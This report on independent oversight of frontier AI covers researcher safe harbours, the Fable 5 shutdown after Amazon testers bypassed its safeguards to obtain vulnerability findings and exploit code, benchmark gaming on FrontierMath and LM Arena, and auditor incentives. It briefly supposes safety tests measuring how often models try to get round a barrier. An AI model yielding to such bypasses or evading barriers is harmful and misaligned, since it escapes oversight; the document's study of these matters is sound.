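Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven developers and found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection. OpenAI, Google and Meta offered rewards for reporting security flaws, known as bug bounties, and legal protection for people who looked for those flaws. Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't be sure of protection until Meta had seen what they found.

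The proposal had some influence. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic later set up a bounty for jailbreaks that work across many requests in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The bounty rewards the findings that worry Anthropic most, so it would not pay a researcher who discovered that Claude treated job applicants unfairly.

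HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it clearly authorise researchers to test their AI systems in good faith and give them legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for ordinary software. A shared text should save researchers from interpreting a different policy for every developer, but it protects them only at companies that adopt it.

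Lawmakers have been slower to act. Klyman and colleagues wanted governments to make safe harbours compulsory if companies wouldn't offer them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, also recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators. California's later law on assessors, SB 813, doesn't guarantee anyone access to a model. Of the official schemes, the EU code comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, because it includes a promise not to retaliate against responsible evaluators.

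Brundage and colleagues support narrower safe harbours, which would apply only to people who follow established best practices and would avoid leaving victims of harm with nobody to hold liable. A professional auditor would easily meet the best-practice condition, but it could be harder for an academic trying a new method that has no established practice to follow.

### The paper behind the Fable 5 restrictions

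The US government's sudden freeze of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 followed an outside test of a released model. The testers worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Soon after Fable 5 came out, they bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

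Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials that he had scheduled about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials.

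Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unexplained national security threat, a source at the company told Axios. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

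The paper wasn't the only influence on the decision. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears about unauthorised Chinese access among the other reported reasons. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan cite. Jassy's call may have affected when the decision was made more than what was decided.

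Few people could read the paper. Anthropic sent a copy privately to Katie Moussouris, who helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and advises the Commerce Department on technology. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

Moussouris thought the government had overreacted. She judged that the researchers had obtained ordinary help with defensive security work, which people who protect software need every day, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic had chosen her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution, but when the company later tightened its safeguards, she criticised that too, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

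Officials had a serious argument for the controls, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. If Amazon's staff could get past those safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might be able to as well. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

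The dispute was therefore about whether the technique had unlocked the dangerous abilities or only abilities that weaker models also had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own comparison, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

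The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often. If Moussouris was right about the paper, users are putting up with these interruptions to fix something that was barely a problem.

### Regulating on unpublished evidence

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders, including representatives of Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls and assess risk more transparently and scientifically, the news agency UNB reported. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper when they signed. They relied on relevant experience with other models but couldn't judge the government's evidence directly, so even the best-informed public opposition to the decision was partly guesswork.

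There are good reasons to keep such a paper private at first. Attackers can use a working method of bypassing a safeguard until the developer blocks it, and a government facing a real threat can't wait for peer review. But these reasons don't explain why only one outside expert read the paper, or why Anthropic had to find her. The Commerce Department could have sent the paper in confidence to three university security groups and asked whether other models could do the same things. Those models were already available, so the groups could have started immediately, without special access from Anthropic. They might have confirmed Anthropic's comparison before the department decided to impose the controls, or at least long before it lifted them.

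Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes outside checking of its findings more important. The Illinois act would bar Amazon from serving as Anthropic's auditor. Yet the company reported a flaw that could reduce the value of its investment, and an independence rule that kept such reports from regulators would be foolish. Readers can take a finding from a conflicted source seriously if other people can repeat it, but if the paper is unpublished, they have to trust the source.

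Influence also matters. Jassy already had a call with the White House scheduled, while a university group with the same finding would probably have written to Anthropic and waited for an answer. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions on frontier models may be justified, told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that they need "a transparent, risk-based process" with consistent standards. The EU's qualified alert, which must give reasons, is closer to such a process.

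Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison is right, and low on range of attacks by Anthropic's account. Moussouris describes a process with several manual steps, which suggests a low score on ease of use as well. Ease of discovery is harder to judge, because the paper was private but the requests resembled everyday ones.

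The scheme would have let officials discuss something more useful than whether Fable had been "jailbroken". But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and has invited only industry partners and model providers to take part. Academics could help test whether different people give the same jailbreak the same score. Without that check, a developer could describe its own flaws as minor and a rival's as severe.

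Anthropic has also opened a channel on HackerOne where security researchers, including those at universities, can report possible ways around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic still decides how serious each finding is, and it didn't specify in its announcement when researchers may publish.

### Free accounts and the cost of computing

Developers also supply many of the tools that academics use. In 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its frontier models for 10,000 researchers that summer, rising to 100,000 through 2027. The program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Each approved researcher can invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total, so 100,000 researchers could represent as few as 20,000 research groups.

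OpenAI illustrates the benefits with the work of Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, who used one of its models to develop a proof about the limits of computation in geometry, then checked and refined the results themselves. Scientists without large grants can get the same tools as well-funded ones. OpenAI doesn't train on participants' data by default, which should reassure people with unpublished results. A researcher who knows a model well from daily work may also notice faults that a short formal assessment would miss.

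OpenAI designed the programme for using models in science, and its announcement doesn't mention testing them for safety. Applicants must belong to a selected university with a high level of research activity, and describe their research and how they intend to use the models in it. R&D World notes that OpenAI's separate Researcher Access Program gives qualifying projects credits for its programming interface, which would suit large tests better.

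Free accounts could make researchers more afraid of suspension. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers feared suspension partly because they needed the same access for their other work. A professor who now writes grant applications, analyses data and runs a five-person group through a free OpenAI workspace has more to lose by testing the model in ways that OpenAI forbids. That risk could deter researchers even if OpenAI never threatened anyone. OpenAI could reduce the worry by promising never to suspend a participant's account for safety research done in good faith.

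Researchers could avoid this problem by paying for access, but serious tests of AI agents have become expensive. Few university groups could pay for the computing used in the Hugging Face investigation, or in OpenAI's browser test of Astra, from an ordinary grant. They can still afford tests that need thousands of short answers, so cost pushes independent research towards chatbots and away from the agents that now worry regulators most.

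Credits from a developer can fill the gap, but the developer chooses who gets them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes, and that some applicants without connections never received a reply. They say overworked staff may be part of the reason. To find out whether companies favour friendly researchers, someone would have to compare accepted and rejected applicants, and the companies hold those records. Klyman and colleagues propose that outside reviewers choose the recipients instead, which would let a developer keep funding the research without deciding who does it.

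### Experts who go to work for developers

Developers also hire people who have advised governments about them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report that recommended safe harbours while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Anthropic has since announced that he will become its first chief global affairs officer.

There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced the report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. Cuéllar led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Anthropic also gains someone who understands why outsiders want access. But the next expert can see that advising a government may lead to a senior job at a developer, and might hesitate to recommend something that every developer would hate.

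Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Applying this to every academic who studies AI would be excessive, since many would have to turn down the most interesting work in their field. A narrower rule could cover academics for perhaps a year after they write official advice or help choose a government's assessors. It would have to allow moves into public service. Kevin Klyman, lead author on the 2025 brief on safe harbours, now works in government, and a regulator would benefit from more people who know how companies treat outside researchers.

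## FrontierMath and the LM Arena leaderboard

Outside researchers can examine tests as well as the AI models being tested. They have done so with two of the best-known measurements in AI: FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Neither measures safety, but developers were involved in both in ways that few readers of the scores knew about. A regulator who relies on industry-funded assessment could run into the same problem.

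### What OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore run its own models on most of FrontierMath as often as it liked.

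This is an advantage even if OpenAI never trains a model on the problems. Developers try many small changes while they build a model, and a hard test helps them see which ones work. If they keep the changes that raise the score, the model gradually fits the test, and its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. OpenAI had promised Epoch AI only verbally that it wouldn't use the material for training. Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the promise didn't clearly rule out using the material to guide development. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company hadn't done that with o3 either, but outsiders couldn't verify this.

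### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch AI had the contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems. Many seem to have assumed that no developer would see their work. Epoch AI told some contributors that an AI laboratory was providing money, but it didn't do this systematically and never named the laboratory.

Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. That day it added a line to the fifth version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The line didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

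A contractor for Epoch AI drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025, in a LessWrong post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it could at least have given all of them a general warning. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to disclose both publicly.

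### Checking OpenAI's score

Epoch AI couldn't confirm the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. Besiroglu's apology described the held-out problems as a safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing them. Glazer personally believed the score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25%: OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since December. So the gap is not evidence of cheating, but anyone who took the 25% as a measure of the released model would have been badly misled.

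The held-out problems have since allowed a better check. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen and 5 of the 28 that it had, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would have produced. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the unseen part of Tier 4, but on the easier tiers it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

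That is only partly reassuring. OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 problems in the easier tiers, so the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI could check this by testing whether models from Google or Anthropic, which haven't seen either set, show the same gap.

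Keeping the problems secret made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more. Together these made up 42% of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI found many of the errors in a review that used AI. Outside mathematicians could hardly have found them, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems.

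One way around this is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems, written in a language that lets a computer check proofs. There are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance, and a correct proof is convincing no matter who paid for the test. But no such proof can show a regulator that a model will refuse to help build a weapon.

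### How votes become a ranking

LM Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

Because some models face stronger opponents than others, Arena ranks them using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model instead of simply counting wins. The method gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Suppose A wins two-thirds of the votes against B, and B wins two-thirds of the votes against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results, so A should beat C four times out of five, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena then converts the strengths into points. A model that leads another by 100 points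 should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

The LM Arena calculation depends on a fair sample of each model's results, enough shared opponents, and voters who keep asking similar kinds of questions.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A score based on a few thousand votes depends partly on luck. For example, a model whose true score is 1,200 might receive either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A developer that enters the model once will get 1,200 on average. If it secretly enters two identical copies and publishes the better score, it will get 1,190 only when both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average rises to 1,205. With five copies, the average is just over 1,209, although the model is no better.

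Real errors can be larger than 10 points, so the gain keeps growing as the number of copies increases. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 identical copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Developers normally enter different variants, which lets them learn what voters like. This may help them choose a better model, or merely a more charming one. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but users found it worse than some models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was slightly different from the one users could get.

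### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the leaderboard covering 243 models from 42 providers and two million votes. They combined Arena's public data with about 5,800 contests they collected from its website between January and March 2025. To identify unnamed models, they asked each one who had made it. This method is approximate because a model can give the wrong answer.

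"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. To measure the benefit of submitting more than one variant, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

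Developers also received questions and votes that they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got just under 30%. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helped by training a small model on different mixtures. On questions drawn from Arena, the model won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so it seems to have become better at Arena's questions without becoming more capable overall.

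Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking, because an old model's results date from a time when voters asked different questions.

Many of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, a developer whose models appear on the leaderboard. Cohere would benefit if its rivals' scores looked inflated. The researchers disclose this, and say the project began when they noticed that Arena was showing a Cohere model less often than its competitors' models. The other researchers came from universities and a nonprofit institute. They included Shayne Longpre and Sayash Kapoor, who had led the proposal for a safe harbour.

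Cohere's involvement is a reason to read the paper critically, but it also made much of the work possible. Unlike a university group without a model on the leaderboard, the company could enter private variants and had 197,000 questions that Arena had sent to its models.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it publishes the best of several scores.

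Arena's stronger argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has a lucky score of 1,210 after 3,000 votes and its next 3,000 average 1,200, its score falls to about 1,205. Arena calculated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would eventually disappear. Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains from a simulation, but Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is more convincing. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. Arena also said the gain in their original plot depended on a spread between variants that they had chosen arbitrarily.

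New votes don't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that voters like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people like. That may be true for someone choosing a chatbot, but a regulator has more reason to worry, because voters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

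Arena also denied favouring large developers. It said any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to "explicitly state" in future that providers could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy hadn't made this clear. Arena counted nine pre-release models from Cohere itself in 2025, including vision models, which was more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. The two sides' figures for open models' share of the data were closer than the dispute suggested. Arena put the share at 40.9%, and the paper's figures add up to 38.6% once fully open-source models are included.

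Arena promised to mark retired models and to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The label would apply only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, so a developer could test 10 without receiving it.

### Who pays for the two projects now

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from donations. Its *Our Funding* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page also lists paid work in 2026 for OpenAI, including an audit of the FrontierMath data, and for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. It also discloses on the page that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. Readers can now take these interests into account,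 which the mathematicians could not do in 2024.

Arena set up a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to developers that September. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with Arena's founders, lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in its description as sources of Arena's money, so Arena now depends partly on companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced that the University of California's investment arm co-led a $150 million funding round in January, so the university where the project began has a financial interest in its success.

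The paid service also includes samples of voters' feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Developers that can afford it may therefore get more of the kind of data that Singh and colleagues found useful for training.

### What outsiders needed to see

Public data would not have exposed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's brief acknowledgement was a clue, but outsiders learned what it meant only because a contractor was willing to write a post about it. The contractor had only second-hand information that OpenAI could see the solutions, so Epoch AI had to confirm it. The post would have been unnecessary if a rule had required test makers to name their funders and everyone with access to the answers.

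Researchers could tell from public records of Arena's past rankings that many models had dropped out of the contests, but they couldn't find the private variants that way. LMArena said in its September 2025 policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its public data. However, Singh and colleagues had found that Arena removed private contests from the data it released, so they had to collect those contests from the website as they took place.

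*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), recommends keeping test questions under strict access controls and housing evaluation outside the frontier developers. It names Epoch AI among the organisations that already do some of this work. FrontierMath was housed outside OpenAI from the beginning, but OpenAI owned the questions. A regulator would need to ask who owns the questions and who can access them, as well as where the evaluator works.

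Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The same idea would help with safety tests. A developer could measure how often each of ten versions of a model tries to get round a barrier, then report only the lowest rate. If it had to report the rate for every version it tested, a university statistician without access to the model could estimate how much of the result was luck.

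## What happens when auditors are paid from a common fund

Knowing who paid for a test lets a regulator treat the result with more care, but it does not make the result more accurate. A stronger remedy is for companies to pay into a common fund whose managers choose and pay the assessor. No government has tried this for AI, but researchers in India have tried it with pollution auditors, and American carmakers have long shared the cost of a respected research institute with the government.

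### When leniency pays

An assessor that finds a serious problem can report it and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk exposure. If the assessor cares only about money, it will leave the problem out when

q × F > p × P

F is the profit the assessor expects from future work for the developer, and q is how much an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing that work. The chance that someone exposes a false report is p, and P is what the assessor would then lose through fines, a withdrawn licence or the departure of other clients.

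Suppose an assessor expects $3 million in future profit from a developer, and an unfavorable report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. An honest unfavorable report would then cost the assessor $1.2 million on average. If a false report has a 2% chance of exposure and exposure would cost $10 million, lying would cost only $200,000 on average, leaving the assessor $1 million better off than if it had reported honestly.

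Back-checks raise p, the chance of exposure, by an amount that depends on how many assessments are repeated and how reliably the second team recognises a false one. If the team repeats a random 20% of assessments and recognises every false one, p rises to about 22%, because a few of the false reports it doesn't check will come out anyway. The expected penalty is then about $2.2 million, so the assessor does better by reporting honestly. If the team recognises only half of the false reports it checks, the expected penalty is $1.18 million, and the assessor still does slightly better by lying.

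A common fund changes the other side of the inequality. If the developer can't replace the assessor, q falls almost to zero, and even a small risk of exposure should be enough. Illinois's ban on shareholdings and bonuses doesn't change q. An assessor paid from a common fund could still take a bribe, or save money by skipping the tests and inventing the results.

Most assessors presumably care about the truth too. The inequality describes the pressure on them, and some will resist it.

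### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a large expected loss of fees (q × F) from giving a low rating, because banks could take their business to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies of credit rating agencies as fitting the model. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities built from bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more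 business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger F. Neither study was an experiment, so something else could explain part of the difference.

The history of the rating agencies suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough to stop an AI assessor from favoring a client, though people sometimes argue that it is. The main rating agencies, like AI assessors, were few, and they had well-known names to protect.

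### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of many of its dirtier factories since 1996, when its High Court set up the scheme. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme has safeguards: an audit firm can serve the same plant for only three years in a row, auditors must renew their certification every two years, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

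These safeguards didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.

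Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges also did audits, but only for an even dirtier class of plants, so they would never audit the plants in the experiment. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half were paid 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

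Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The back-checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
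| False "compliant" readings, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system, so more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

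The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raise the overall estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues have reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

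The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had reason to fear the regulator, so honest reports led them to clean up. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

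### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor could still win business by being lenient. If the fee rose but nobody checked the readings, the auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

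The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it started at the same time for every plant in the new system, so another change that year could have contributed to the jump.

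A government that copied only the central fund would therefore be relying on a part of the reform that has not been tested on its own. It would also have to keep auditors and back-checkers honest for longer than two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the two groups might eventually collude. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, although their figure for the cost of reducing pollution is incomplete.

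### The Health Effects Institute

Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fund the Health Effects Institute, which has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. As of 2000, the institute typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* page still describes "balanced funding" from the EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry.

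The institute divides its scientific work between two committees of outside experts. The Research Committee develops the programme and selects studies. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in the selection, assesses the results once the researchers have finished. It publishes its commentary alongside the researchers' report, so readers can see where the reviewers disagree. The sponsors don't select the studies or judge their results.

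The best-known test of this arrangement began with the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993. The study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles.

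Industry and members of Congress wanted to see the data. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential, and critics accused them of using "secret science". Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it full access to the data.

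The Health Effects Institute appointed an expert panel that included two scientists who had published criticisms of the evidence, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). The panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa from 13 applicants, after checking for ties to the original researchers and for advocacy about the new limits. An advisory board with members from General Motors, Mobil, the American Lung Association and the EPA commented on the plans. The original researchers answered questions but took no part in the reanalysis, and a special panel of the Review Committee assessed the results.

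Krewski's team first checked samples of questionnaires and death certificates against the data, then repeated the original calculations. For the Six Cities study, the relative risk was originally estimated at 1.26, meaning 26% more deaths in the most polluted city, and the new estimate was 1.28. For the American Cancer Society study, the estimate went from 1.17 to 1.18.

The team found mistakes, including a programming error that had left 5,421 deaths of women out of the American Cancer Society study. Including them slightly strengthened the result. But when the team allowed for the fall in particle levels over the years of the Six Cities study, the link between particles and deaths became much smaller, though it remained statistically significant. The link in the American Cancer Society study also shrank when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more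 than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. This was more useful than a simple pass or fail, and both sides had reason to take it seriously.

The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis is the strongest case that industry money can support trusted research. Carmakers paid part of the institute's budget and industry scientists could comment on the plan, yet the reanalysis upheld evidence for pollution limits that many companies opposed. Carmakers weren't the only companies affected, since the limits were also costly for power plants that burn fossil fuels. But the institute has continued to publish work that carmakers may not welcome. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions have probably reduced adverse birth outcomes.

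### The accounting regulator

The levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a different kind of precedent, because it pays for inspecting audits and for investigating and fining auditors, not for the audits themselves. A 2002 law imposed the levy on public companies, and a later law extended it to broker-dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. Unlike FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, the board gets most of its money from the clients of the firms it supervises.

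Each public company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In the inequality, the board raises p and P but doesn't change q × F. In 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. An AI version of the PCAOB could inspect assessors' work, but a developer could still drop an assessor it disliked.

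### A pooled fund for AI

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fund that would address both sides of the inequality. A law would require developers to pay in advance, and those whose models needed more assessment would pay more. Companies that use other developers' AI would contribute later, as the scheme grew. An administrator would run the fund, and neither developers nor assessors would help govern it.

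To win an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan for its tests. Members of the administrator's allocation committee would serve fixed terms and declare their interests. The administrator would compare costs only among bids that met standards of expertise and security. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The IVO would receive its fee in stages as it finished agreed parts of the work. It wouldn't earn more for a favourable report or for finding more failures, so it would have no financial reason to skew its findings either way.

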